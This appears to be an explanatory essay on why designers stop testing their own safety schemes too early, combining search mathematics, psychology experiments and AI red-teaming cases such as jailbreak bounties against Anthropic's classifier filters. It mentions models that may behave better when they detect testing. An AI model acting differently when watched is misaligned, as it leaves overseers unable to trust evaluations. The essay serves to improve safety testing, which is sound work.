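# Premature stopping when designers test their own safety schemes

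## What does it mean to stop searching for flaws too early?

People who design something to prevent harm usually test it before anyone relies on it and decide for themselves when to stop. Premature stopping is the mistake of ending the search for flaws while more testing is still worth the time and money, given the harm a missed flaw would do to everyone, not just to those who pay for the testing. Cryptographers and programmers encountered this problem decades ago, and companies that build advanced AI now face it each time they release a model.

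A safety scheme is any design meant to prevent harm, such as a cipher, a filter on an AI model, or a plan for aligning a model (getting it to pursue the aims its developers intend). The designer is the person, team or company that built the scheme and has a stake in its success. The stopping rule is the condition that ends a search for flaws, such as running out of money or going a month without finding anything new. Every search has a stopping rule, even if nobody writes it down.

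In one well-documented case, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, built a prototype filter against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training forbids. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a list. None of them found one, though the company offered a reward of up to $15,000.

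A team could reasonably stop after that result. Anthropic continued, partly because the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. In February 2025 it opened an updated version to the public for a week. The filter held for the first five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got past all eight questions, one of them with what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak. By then participants had put in about 3,700 hours. The two tests are only loosely comparable, since the versions differed and an automatic grader gave the public attackers quicker feedback than a real criminal would get. Still, a five-day test would have given Anthropic a second clean result and missed the successful attacks.

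The problem there was time, but a search can also fail because testers look in the wrong places, and then more time may not help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic filter that bounty hunters attacked with 569,000 queries. The bounty hunters found five serious weaknesses but no universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

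The designer often also decides what counts as a flaw. Of the four people who beat the public test, Anthropic ruled that one had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case, and two did not qualify. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that when a hacker claimed a jailbreak of the company's Claude Fable 5 model shortly after its launch, the company denied that it was real and stressed how extensively it had tested the model. Past testing is a fair reason to doubt that a jailbreak exists, but once somebody presents one, it should be judged by whether it works.

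### What an empty search shows

Suppose that a team, before it starts, gives probability p to its scheme having a serious flaw. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search finds the flaw if the flaw is there. The search can come up empty in two ways. Either there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − p, or there is one and the team missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). Together these make 1 − pd, and the second as a share of the total is what the team wants to know:

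chance that a flaw remains = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the chance that a scheme has a flaw before testing, p, is 0.5. A team that finds nothing, and believes its search had a 0.9 chance (d) of finding the flaw if there was one, divides 0.05 by 0.55 and concludes that there is a 9% chance that a flaw remains. If d was really 0.3, the chance is 41%, even though the tests and results are the same. When Anthropic writes of its model Claude Fable 5.1 that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", how strongly this suggests that none exists depends on how likely the testing was to find one.

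The formula is standard in the mathematics of searching for lost objects. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) applied it to an object hidden in one of several boxes, where a searcher may look in the right box and overlook it. Each failed look makes that box less likely to hold the object and the other boxes more likely. The same shift causes trouble when a team tests in the wrong places. Suppose the 50% chance of a flaw is split equally between a kind the team tests for and a kind it never thought of. After an empty search with d = 0.9 for the first kind, the chance that some flaw remains is still 35%. Repeating the tests until they rule out the first kind lowers the chance to 33%, and further repeats can't lower it any more. A later paper, *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, includes an "unsearchable" location like this and a penalty for giving up without finding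 the object.

Tests of AI models cluster around similar prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so it is unknown how closely the test prompts resemble what real attackers type. Employers can also narrow the search. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), found that some testers worked from lists of sensitive keywords and looked only for those.

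Even careful people with nothing to gain can badly misestimate d. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, two ships listened for 31 days for the beacons on its flight recorders. They heard nothing, and in August a sonar search went to an area they had not covered. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later estimated the probability that the ships would have detected a beacon. They capped the sensors' detection probability at 0.9, because in past searches such estimates "tend to be optimistic", then allowed for beacons destroyed in the crash and got 0.77. In April 2011 searchers found the wreck in water that the ships had covered thoroughly. A recovered beacon gave no signal even on a fully charged battery, so the true detection probability was probably close to zero. The analysts had doubted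 the beacons and drawn a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map.

A team that does not know d, the chance that its search would find an existing flaw, can include that uncertainty in the calculation. If a flaw was 50% likely at the start, and 0.9 and 0.3 seem equally likely values of d, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to 29%. It also raises the probability that d is 0.3 from 50% to about 61%, because a weak search is more likely to find nothing than a strong one.

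It would be better to measure d. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, proposed scattering dummy targets over the search area and counting how many the searcher detects. In one of their examples, where the searcher had to be almost sure of finding the object if it was there, dummies cut the expected search time from 13.3 units to 4.3. Where a much lower chance of success was enough, they saved almost no time. In AI testing, the equivalent of a dummy is a model that the testers know has the fault. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their tests catch them. Even that figure may overstate how well the search works, since a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better during the test than in use.

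### When another hour is worth its cost

A 9% chance of a flaw may be a good reason to stop or a terrible one, depending on what the flaw would do. Ross gave each look a cost and the find a reward, and proved that a searcher should never stop while some look brings in more on average than it costs. For a safety scheme the reward is the harm averted by finding the flaw and fixing it. Another hour is therefore worthwhile while

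(chance a flaw remains) × (chance the hour finds it, if it is there) × (harm avoided) > cost of the hour

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flaw remains, an hour of testing has a 1% chance of finding it if it does, and the flaw would do $100 million of harm. The hour is worth 0.1 × 0.01 × $100 million = $100,000. If it costs $5,000, the team should keep testing. But a developer who would bear only 1% of the harm values the same hour at $1,000, so they stop.

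If everyone's losses are counted, testing should continue until the chance of a flaw falls to 0.5%. If each hour has the same independent 1% chance of finding an existing flaw, that takes about 300 more hours, costs at most about $1.5 million, and avoids roughly $9.5 million of expected harm. A developer who bears 1% of the losses would not pay for a single hour unless the chance of a flaw were above 50%.

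Looking one step ahead is safer as a reason to continue than as a reason to stop. In an example from Ross, an object is in one of two boxes, with probabilities of 40% and 60%. Each look costs 50 and finding the object pays 100. A look in the first box never misses the object if it is there, while a look in the second misses it 35% of the time. No plan limited to one or two looks makes a profit on average, but a plan that allows three makes a small one. A team that needs three weeks to build an automated attack tool could be in the same position, because no single week of work is worthwhile on its own but the finished tool might justify all three. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that looking one step ahead is broadly enough if, once the next step has stopped being worthwhile, no later result can make it worthwhile again.

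Proofreading can meet that requirement, and it also shows why searching for ever is a mistake. In the chapter's model, each reading has a cost and so does each misprint left in the text, and the best rule is to stop when the next reading will probably find too few misprints to justify its cost. If 100 misprints are expected, each reading catches half of those left, and a reading costs as much as five missed misprints, the right number of readings is four, and about six misprints go to print. For a safety scheme, another round of testing also means delay, and a safeguard protects nobody while it is still in testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem, and so calls for continued monitoring afterwards. Monitoring continues the search, but by then a flaw may be discovered because it has hurt users.

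Kaur weighs the harms of the release decision in the same way. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, release makes sense only once the odds of a flaw fall to 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, a search that finds nothing lowers them that far if it had a 0.99 probability of detecting a flaw that was there. With a detection probability of 0.9, the odds fall only to 1 to 10. A separate statistical literature covers how many tests are needed to support such a detection probability.

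### Three causes of early stopping

In some industries, designers have standards to guide this judgement. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point to those for car electronics and aircraft software, which can set how much rigour a given level of risk requires. They found no such standard for the most advanced AI, so its developers had to decide for themselves how much was enough. Someone in that position can stop too early for three different reasons.

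One way to stop too early is to overrate the search. If a team thinks d, the chance that its search would find an existing flaw, is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, it will get the wrong answer even if the rest of its calculation is correct. A team can make this mistake without any bad motive, as the Air France search shows. It can correct its estimate by testing the search on planted flaws or on a model with a known fault.

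Motivated stopping is harder to spot. It means ending a search sooner when the evidence so far favours the answer one wants. A fair-minded searcher also grows more confident with each hour that turns up no flaw, so stopping after good results does not by itself show bias. The sign of bias is that the same team would have kept looking if the same evidence had been about a rival's scheme. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether people apply this double standard. Measuring d more accurately would help less here, because a team that likes its answer can always judge the measurement good enough.

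The last cause is that other people bear the harm. The developer that counted $1,000 in the example above, where society should count $100,000, may know d exactly and have no wish to fool anyone. It stops early because stopping early is cheaper for it. Better statistics will not change that, but making the developer pay for more of the harm might, or giving the decision to someone who answers to the people at risk.

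The three are hard to tell apart in practice. According to *Organization Matters*, development is typically finished before red teaming begins, so anything the testers find can mean expensive rework, and the organisation may resist. One account in the study describes "subtle directives from various leaders" that the team's way of testing was unsustainable. Those leaders may have thought the testers had already found everything, or they may not have wanted to hear about more flaws. They may also have been right about the cost to the company but failed to consider the harm to everyone else.

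## Why do people stop looking when they like the answer?

Psychologists test whether people stop looking sooner when they like the answer by giving everyone the same evidence and varying only which answer they hope for.

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told subjects that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each subject wetted a test strip with saliva and watched for it to turn green, but the strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some subjects believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and the others believed it meant they were healthy. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose account appears in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, the subjects who hoped for green waited a lot longer before accepting the result. In a second experiment, subjects turned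 over cards with damning information about a student's intelligence. Those who disliked the student stopped much sooner than those who liked the student.

The test strip result could have an explanation other than bias. A dangerous deficiency is presumably rare, so a subject who seemed to have one had some reason to doubt the strip. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, make this objection to a similar finding, that patients seek a second opinion more often after bad news than after good. Similarly, if a scheme has passed a hundred tests and fails the next, it is sensible for the designer to check whether something went wrong with the test. An experiment can rule this explanation out by making good and bad news equally likely.

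### The factory game

Gesiarz and colleagues had people play a computer game in which they watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and decided which of two factories they were in. In the television factory, each item had a 60% chance of being a television and a 40% chance of being a telephone. In the telephone factory, the odds were reversed. The computer chose between the factories with equal probability each round, and players could watch as long as they liked before answering.

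The researchers also told each player that they had "invested" in one type of factory. Players earned a bonus for each round in that factory and took a loss for each round in the other, whatever they answered. Separately, they gained points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones. Wishful thinking could therefore only cost them money, and the researchers quizzed them beforehand to check that they understood this.

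The 84 players included in the analysis still favoured the answer they wanted. They watched fewer items before deciding that they were in the factory they had invested in, and they settled for weaker evidence. When they were in the bad factory, they took it for the good one 31% of the time. They made the opposite mistake 25% of the time. A second experiment with 92 people gave the same pattern.

This bias is small. A player with no preference would presumably make both mistakes at about the same rate, near 28%, so players with the preference mistook roughly three more bad factories in a hundred for good ones. The bias would also be easy to miss. The two factories were equally common, so the error rates imply that about 29% of the welcome verdicts were wrong, compared with 26% of the unwelcome ones. Gesiarz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the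 two.

The researchers used a drift-diffusion model to work out how the preference had its effect. The model treats a decision as a running tally that moves between two thresholds, one for each answer. Each item moves the tally towards one of the thresholds, with some random variation, and the player answers when the tally reaches one. A preference can make the tally start closer to the desired answer or move towards it faster.

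The model with both biases fitted the players' choices better than five alternatives did. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 1 is the desired answer, the average starting point was 0.512, and 62% of players started above 0.5. The second bias was more common, with the tally moving faster for 87% of players when they were in the factory they wanted.

More testing can reduce a bias that comes from a head start for the welcome answer, because the head start counts for less as evidence builds up. But if people always give welcome evidence more weight than unwelcome evidence, more testing does not remove the bias, and Gesiarz and colleagues warn that the bias could even grow.

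### When someone else bears the harm

The players in the factory game paid for their own mistakes. *Fishing for Good News* (Chen and Heese, 2021) studied people whose mistakes would hurt somebody else. Its 496 participants, mostly students in Bonn, chose between two options without knowing which one would take €4 from another participant. For 250 of them, one option also paid a €1.25 bonus. The other 246 had nothing to gain either way. At the start, there was a 35% chance that the bonus option was the harmless one.

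Before choosing, people could draw balls from a computerised box, and the colour of each ball was a clue to which option was harmless. The draws were free and took less than a second. After each one, the screen displayed the correct probability, so nobody had to work out what the evidence meant. This largely removed the second bias in the factory game, giving welcome evidence too much weight, so the experiment could focus on when people decided to stop drawing.

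The bonus affected whether people drew again, starting with the first ball. Chen and Heese's estimates imply that when that ball suggested the bonus option was harmless, 83% of the people who could earn the bonus drew again, compared with 97% of those who couldn't. After two balls that suggested the option was harmful, 82% of those who could earn the bonus continued, compared with 58% of the others.

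Over the whole search, people with a bonus at stake stopped at a 25% lower rate than the others when most of their evidence so far was bad news, and at a 15% higher rate when most of it was good news. The statistical support is weaker for the 15% increase than for the 25% decrease or for the difference between the two effects.

Chen and Heese explain this as a sensible strategy for someone who wants both the money and a clear conscience. After bad news, such a person has little to lose by drawing another ball, which may make the bonus look harmless or make them surer that giving it up was right. After good news, another ball might undo that news. The effects were larger among people who did well on a short reasoning test, at 32% and 27%, and not statistically significant among those who did worse. The second group was smaller, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives no reason to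 think that clever engineers are less prone to stopping early.

The same motive can therefore make a search longer as well as shorter, and in this experiment the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. People with a bonus at stake chose the harmful option 32% of the time, against 27% for the others, not a statistically significant difference. Chen and Heese estimated that the bonus made people more willing to choose the harmful option at any given level of evidence, but also led them to gather more useful evidence. The published version, *Fishing for Good News* (Chen and Heese, 2026), reports no evidence that the selfish motive made things worse for others, and suggests that the search for good news is the reason.

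The five-point gap is weak reassurance because, with groups of this size, it is compatible with both no extra harm and an increase of more than ten points. The people with nothing to gain were also a low standard for comparison. Half of them drew five balls or fewer, although drawing 100 would have taken about 30 seconds and made them almost certain.

A search of the usual length can also be badly biased. Suppose each test of a flawed scheme gives a bad result 60% of the time and a good result 40% of the time, and that these odds are reversed for a sound scheme. An even-handed tester stops when either kind of result is three ahead, and passes 23% of flawed schemes. A hopeful tester passes a scheme when good results are two ahead but rejects it only when bad results are four ahead, and passes 39% of flawed schemes. Both testers run about eight tests on average on a flawed scheme, so a manager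 who only counted tests would not notice the bias.

### How to recognise a motivated search

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the two halves of this pattern in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007). Motivated continuation means that people put off a conclusion because the evidence points to one they don't want. His example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, a smoker and paid consultant to tobacco firms, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer.

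Yudkowsky suggests suspecting motivated stopping when someone reaches a comfortable conclusion and leaves plenty of quick, cheap evidence ungathered. He suggests suspecting motivated continuation when the evidence looks bad and someone asks for more evidence that is expensive and slow to get. A safety team could do both with the same scheme if it accepted a clean result after a short test, then responded to a reported flaw by asking for a long study of whether the flaw is real and kept the scheme in use in the meantime.

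The first sign is useful, but it doesn't identify the cause. In Bonn the evidence was free and almost instant, and people with nothing to gain also left most of it uncollected. Some people tend to decide early. *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* (Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute, 2021) reviews evidence of this habit in the general population, including in tasks where people have no reason to prefer either answer.

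What people want to be true can also affect which evidence they check. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave 44 students a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in emotional lability, meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. The students then tested a claim that everyone of one type in a certain study had died early. They chose two of four cards to turn over, each representing a person in that study. The correct choice was the two cards that could disprove the claim. Among students for whom the claim implied an early death, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the rest.

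Dawson and colleagues explain the gap by suggesting that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. The students who did badly had no strong reason to want the claim to be true. They just weren't trying to refute it, and even people with no stake in an idea tend to test cases where they expect it to hold. If this carries over to safety testing, a tester who wants the scheme to fail may find more flaws than one who doesn't care either way.

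### Would engineers do the same?

None of these people had built the thing they were judging. The factory players had "invested" in a factory only because the researchers assigned it to them, and their opening balance of 5,000 points was worth 50 cents. If such a slight preference can bias a search, a designer with years of work and a career at stake might be biased much more. This is a guess, because neither the factory game nor the Bonn experiment compared a small stake with a large one.

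Chen and Heese's theory gives some idea of what to expect. Let r be what a person gains from the favourable answer, and let θ be how bad they would feel if they were certain that they had caused harm. In their simplest example, discomfort grows with the square of the chance of harm. For someone who would give up the gain if harm were certain, and who can gather evidence for free, their equations then lead to:

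confidence at which the person stops and takes the gain = √(1 − r/θ)

If the gain is 19% as large as the discomfort, the person stops at 90% confidence that the choice is harmless. If it is 51% as large, they stop at 70%. Anyone who starts out more confident than that doesn't search at all. A designer who begins 80% sure that a scheme is safe would skip testing if the gain were more than 36% as large as the discomfort. Something like this happened in Bonn, where 26 people with a bonus at stake drew no balls and 25 of them chose the bonus. But the formula overestimates how much people with nothing to gain will search, since it assumes they continue until they are certain.

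On this account, a larger stake makes the bias worse only if the gain from a favourable answer grows faster than what the designer would lose by being wrong. If both double, the stopping point does not change. A company that would have to pay for an accident has a larger θ than one that would not, even if its engineers are equally keen to finish.

A larger stake could also make people more careful. Kunda (1990), reviewing research on motivated reasoning, concludes that people who want to be accurate try harder and attend more closely to relevant information. However, Heidi Gardner studied 78 audit and consulting teams and found that pressure on high-stakes projects increased motivation but also made teams more likely to behave in ways that hurt their performance, according to the abstract of her paper, which appears in Lewis (2012), in *Better Judgment*.

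Engineers also have professional standards, which the players and students did not, and these could help. Kunda writes in *The case for motivated reasoning* that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A written test plan and a sceptical colleague make that harder. But a safety team rarely knows how likely its tests were to find a flaw, so it has far more room for a convenient estimate than the Bonn subjects, who could read the exact probability off a screen. Training doesn't guarantee impartiality either. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues cite research in which forensic experts leaned towards the side that had asked for their opinion.

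Testing a safety scheme also differs from these experiments in the kind of evidence it produces. In the games, good and bad clues were mixed, and each shifted the odds a little. In a search for flaws, one confirmed flaw can settle whether the scheme is safe, while each test that finds nothing is a small piece of good news. A team with weak tests may see only good news for months, even if its scheme is flawed. It would have many chances to stop because it liked the results, and few of the setbacks that kept people searching in Bonn.

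## Why does a designer's own search miss what a stranger finds?

A search can miss something even when the searcher doesn't care what the answer is, because everyone starts with some idea of where to look. A stranger may find what the designer missed just by starting with a different idea.

### The 2-4-6 puzzle

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reasons for choosing them, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

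Wason's rule was that the numbers go up. One student, aged 19, tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fitted, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. When Wason told her this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. This was also wrong, and her next two answers were much the same idea reworded. Eventually she tried 1-4-9, where the steps are unequal, and got the rule after 17 minutes. Almost every set she had tried before then fitted both her own idea and Wason's rule, so she could not tell from the results which was right.

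Only six of the 29 students gave the right rule on their first try. Another 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing, and the 22 tried fewer than four. Testing more sets would not have been enough, because endless sets of numbers go up by two and 15 of the 22 never tried a set that conflicted with a reason they had written down.

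Wason designed the puzzle to mislead people, since 2-4-6 suggests a much narrower rule than the real one. He also accepted that some students may have assumed only one rule could fit. The students had someone to tell them when they were wrong, but a designer who tests a safety scheme alone may not discover a mistake until somebody breaks the scheme.

### When it makes sense to test what you expect

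Wason's students mostly tested cases in which they expected their idea to hold, which psychologists call a positive test strategy. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that this is often a good way to find out that an idea is wrong. In one of their examples, a manufacturer believes that television adverts are the way to sell its products. Trying more television adverts will reveal the mistake if only prime-time ones work. But if magazine adverts work too, the television adverts will keep succeeding and the manufacturer will never learn its idea was too narrow.

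Klayman and Ha's case for positive testing depends on the thing being predicted being rare. Let t be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose that the searcher's idea picks out a share of about the same size. Then:

chance that a positive test exposes an error = (chance that a negative test does) × (1 − t) / t

A negative test checks a case that a theory does not pick out. Suppose 1% of prompts get past a filter, and the designer has a theory about which ones do. The theory also picks out 1% of prompts, but only half of those get past. Testing a prompt that the theory picks out has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake. A negative test has a chance of about 0.5%, because the prompts that the theory missed are scattered among the remaining 99%.

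A designer's wrong predictions about a safety filter are not equally serious. If the designer expected a prompt to get through and the filter blocked it, no harm is done. The dangerous prompt is one that gets through when the designer expected the filter to block it. Positive testing can't reveal that prompt, because it tries only the prompts the designer expects to get through. Klayman and Ha accept that testing other cases makes sense when a missed case could do great harm, as with a serious infectious disease.

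They also describe a quicker way to find such gaps, by starting with known failures and checking whether they fit the designer's theory. In the filter example, half of the prompts that get through don't fit the theory, so each known failure has a 50% chance of exposing the gap, compared with 0.5% for a prompt chosen at random from outside the theory. But the failures need to come from someone else, because any that the designer found by testing cases that fit the theory will fit it too.

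### Chess players who thought they were looking elsewhere

Experiments on chess players suggest that designers can sincerely but mistakenly believe they looked for other kinds of flaw. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eyes of expert players who had found one solution to a chess problem and said they were looking for a better one. The players kept looking back at the parts of the board that mattered for the solution they already had.

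The same researchers give more detail in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. (*Einstellung* is German for a mental set, here a familiar idea that keeps people from finding a better one.) The chess position contained a well-known win in five moves and a less familiar win in three. The players in the eye-tracking study were Candidate Masters, well above the average tournament player. All of them saw the five-move win, but none found the shorter one. Another group of Candidate Masters saw almost the same position, with one piece moved so that the familiar win no longer worked, and all of them found the three-move win.

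Stronger players found the shorter win more often, but many still missed it. In an earlier experiment with the same problem, half of the International Masters found it, compared with 18% of the Masters, who rank just below them. All of these players could find it once the familiar win was removed. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat them in a game.

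A designer who says "I looked hard for another way in and found nothing" may be honestly describing what they were trying to do, but the statement is poor evidence of where they looked. A team that estimates its chance of finding a flaw from the hours it spent searching could therefore overrate its search. A list of every case tested would be better evidence, because someone else could check whether the cases cluster around one idea.

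The effect has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave four chess problems to 17 experts and 17 novices. In one problem, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three, the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and they gradually looked away from that part of the board. If safety testing works the same way, a scheme that performs fairly well is more likely to hold its designer's attention than one that plainly fails.

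Sheridan and Reingold also warn against reading too much into where people look. Experts who found the best move kept glancing back at the familiar area, apparently to work out how their new plan would affect the pieces there. The basic result isn't limited to chess. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) reports that people did worse at an anagram when some of its letters already spelled a familiar word.

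### Letting someone else choose the evidence

In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2022), people saw two patches of dots and judged which had more. They then had a few seconds to look at the patches again, dividing the time as they liked, before making a final choice. They spent longer on the patch they had already chosen, especially when they felt confident. The more they favoured it in this second look, the less likely they were to change their minds. If designers do the same with the answers they already have, a fixed list of things to examine might help.

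In a second experiment, 18 people also did a version in which the researchers decided how long each patch stayed on the screen. On two-thirds of the trials, one patch appeared for three times as long as the other. This time, uneven viewing had no significant effect on the final choice. Perhaps people who already meant to keep their answer tended to look at it longer when they were free to do so, though Kaanders and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation.

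Fixing the viewing times did not make people more accurate, though, and they changed their minds about as often as before. So the experiment gives some reason to think that a test list written by someone else would stop a designer's preferences from influencing the verdict through the choice of what to examine, but no reason to expect the verdict to be right more often. People in the experiment only had to compare two patches of dots in plain view, whereas in a search for flaws, someone else's list could also include cases the designer would never have thought of.

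### Judging your own argument as a stranger would

People may also test an idea differently when it is their own. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, students tried to disprove hypotheses they only had to assess, but used a different strategy when they had also thought up the hypotheses.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to make people judge their own arguments as a stranger would. The researchers gave 237 people five short logic problems and asked them to explain each answer. Participants then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another person, and they could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and explanation as the other person's, and told the participant that they had originally given a different answer.

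About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch, and the main analysis left them out. Among the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected arguments for wrong answers more often (66%) than arguments for right ones (41%), and the share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. A second experiment with 174 people gave similar results, with 58% rejecting their own argument.

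In that second experiment, people gave a quick answer, then wrote a justification and could change their answer. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, not a statistically significant difference. Writing out their reasons did little to help them notice that the reasons were bad. A designer who writes a careful explanation of why a scheme is safe might likewise learn little from writing it.

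There are two reasons for caution. People who noticed the switch tended to have done better on the problems, so those who missed it may just have been paying less attention, as Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out. The trick also changed two things at once, because people believed both that the argument was someone else's and that it contradicted their own answer. Trouche and colleagues think the disagreement makes people examine an argument closely. If so, an outsider who already believes in a scheme may be almost as lenient as its designer.

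### Why people miss rare flaws

Even someone who looks in the right place may miss a flaw, and this happens more often when flaws are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Mitroff and Biggs studied it across millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The searches came from a game with 78 kinds of illegal item to find, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

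Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) avoided this problem by using the same breast scans in two settings. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together, so half the scans showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this study for a miss rate of up to 30% among radiologists.

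Designers miss what a stranger finds partly because they stop searching too soon. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that people who rarely find a target seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one, and give up sooner when they see nothing. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that they also look at fewer objects. Finding nothing for a long time is enough to make people search less thoroughly, even if they aren't hoping to find nothing.

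This matters for safety schemes because a good scheme has few flaws, and each repair leaves fewer. The team may therefore become less likely to catch each remaining flaw just as a run of good results makes it more confident. Suppose its reviewers catch 92% of planted flaws when these turn up often, but would catch only 27% of very rare flaws. If the team relies on the 92% figure, it will be far too confident after a search that finds nothing. Teams that measure their search this way should therefore plant flaws sparingly, as Evans and colleagues did.

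The numbers from games and hospitals may not apply to other kinds of testing. The effect is more of a worry when people read through thousands of harmless outputs looking for a bad one than when a program applies the same check to every output, since lapses in concentration don't affect the program.

### What a designer can do alone

A common piece of advice is to consider the opposite, which means asking why one's conclusion might be wrong. In a variant of Wason's puzzle that Klayman and Ha describe, the experimenters called sets of rising numbers DAX and all other sets MED, instead of answering yes or no. People did much better, even though they ran fewer negative tests than usual. They treated MED as a second rule to discover and tried examples of it. A designer could consider the opposite in the same way, by writing down a theory of how the scheme fails and testing it as seriously as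 the theory that it works. The benefit might be smaller for a designer, who wants one of the theories to be true, than for people with no reason to prefer DAX to MED.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and tries to explain why. None of these experiments tested premortems, but Wason gave his students real news of failure by telling them when their rules were wrong. Of the 22 whose first answer was wrong, ten gave the right rule at their next attempt, nine gave another wrong one, and three never announced another. The news clearly helped some students look elsewhere, but after a wrong announcement, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted the rejected rule more than half the time. An imagined failure is presumably less persuasive than a real one, so a premortem may leave many people searching close to their original idea.

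A designer can also come back later and look again, as writers do when they proofread their own work. How much this helps depends on why the designer missed the flaw the first time. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed them each display twice. When the letters were clear, the misses were almost entirely random, so someone who overlooked a T the first time was no more likely than usual to overlook it again. When some letters were faint and the background was noisy, people missed some of the same targets both times.

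Their model shows what a second look can achieve. Let u be the share of flaws that a searcher can't see however often they look, and let s be the chance of missing any other flaw on a single look. Then:

share missed after two looks = u + (1 − u) × s²

Suppose a searcher can't see 10% of flaws (u) and has a 20% chance of missing each of the others on any one look (s). The searcher misses 28% of flaws on the first look, and about 14% remain unfound after the second. A third look brings this down to about 11%, but more looks can't bring it below 10%. Targets that people can't see may be common in difficult searches. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of displays that mixed easy and hard targets, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

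These people were looking for letters in displays that someone else had made, so the results don't show whether authors are worse than other readers at finding their own mistakes, or whether waiting a week would help. An old idea can persist for a short time. Bilalić and colleagues found that players who had first worked on the position with the familiar win took 78 seconds to find the shorter win after the familiar one was removed. Similar players who had never seen the first position took 37 seconds.

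The low-prevalence effect is harder to reduce, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as particularly stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports on seven attempted remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was mixing in short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. Rewards may help too, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal.

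A designer could copy the bursts by practising on a batch of known flaws, with the answers available, before each long review. More false alarms would be acceptable if each took a few minutes to check and a missed flaw could do serious harm. But the practice flaws would have to resemble the real ones, and a designer who chose them without help would probably choose the kinds they already knew to look for.

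## What happens when programmers test their own programs?

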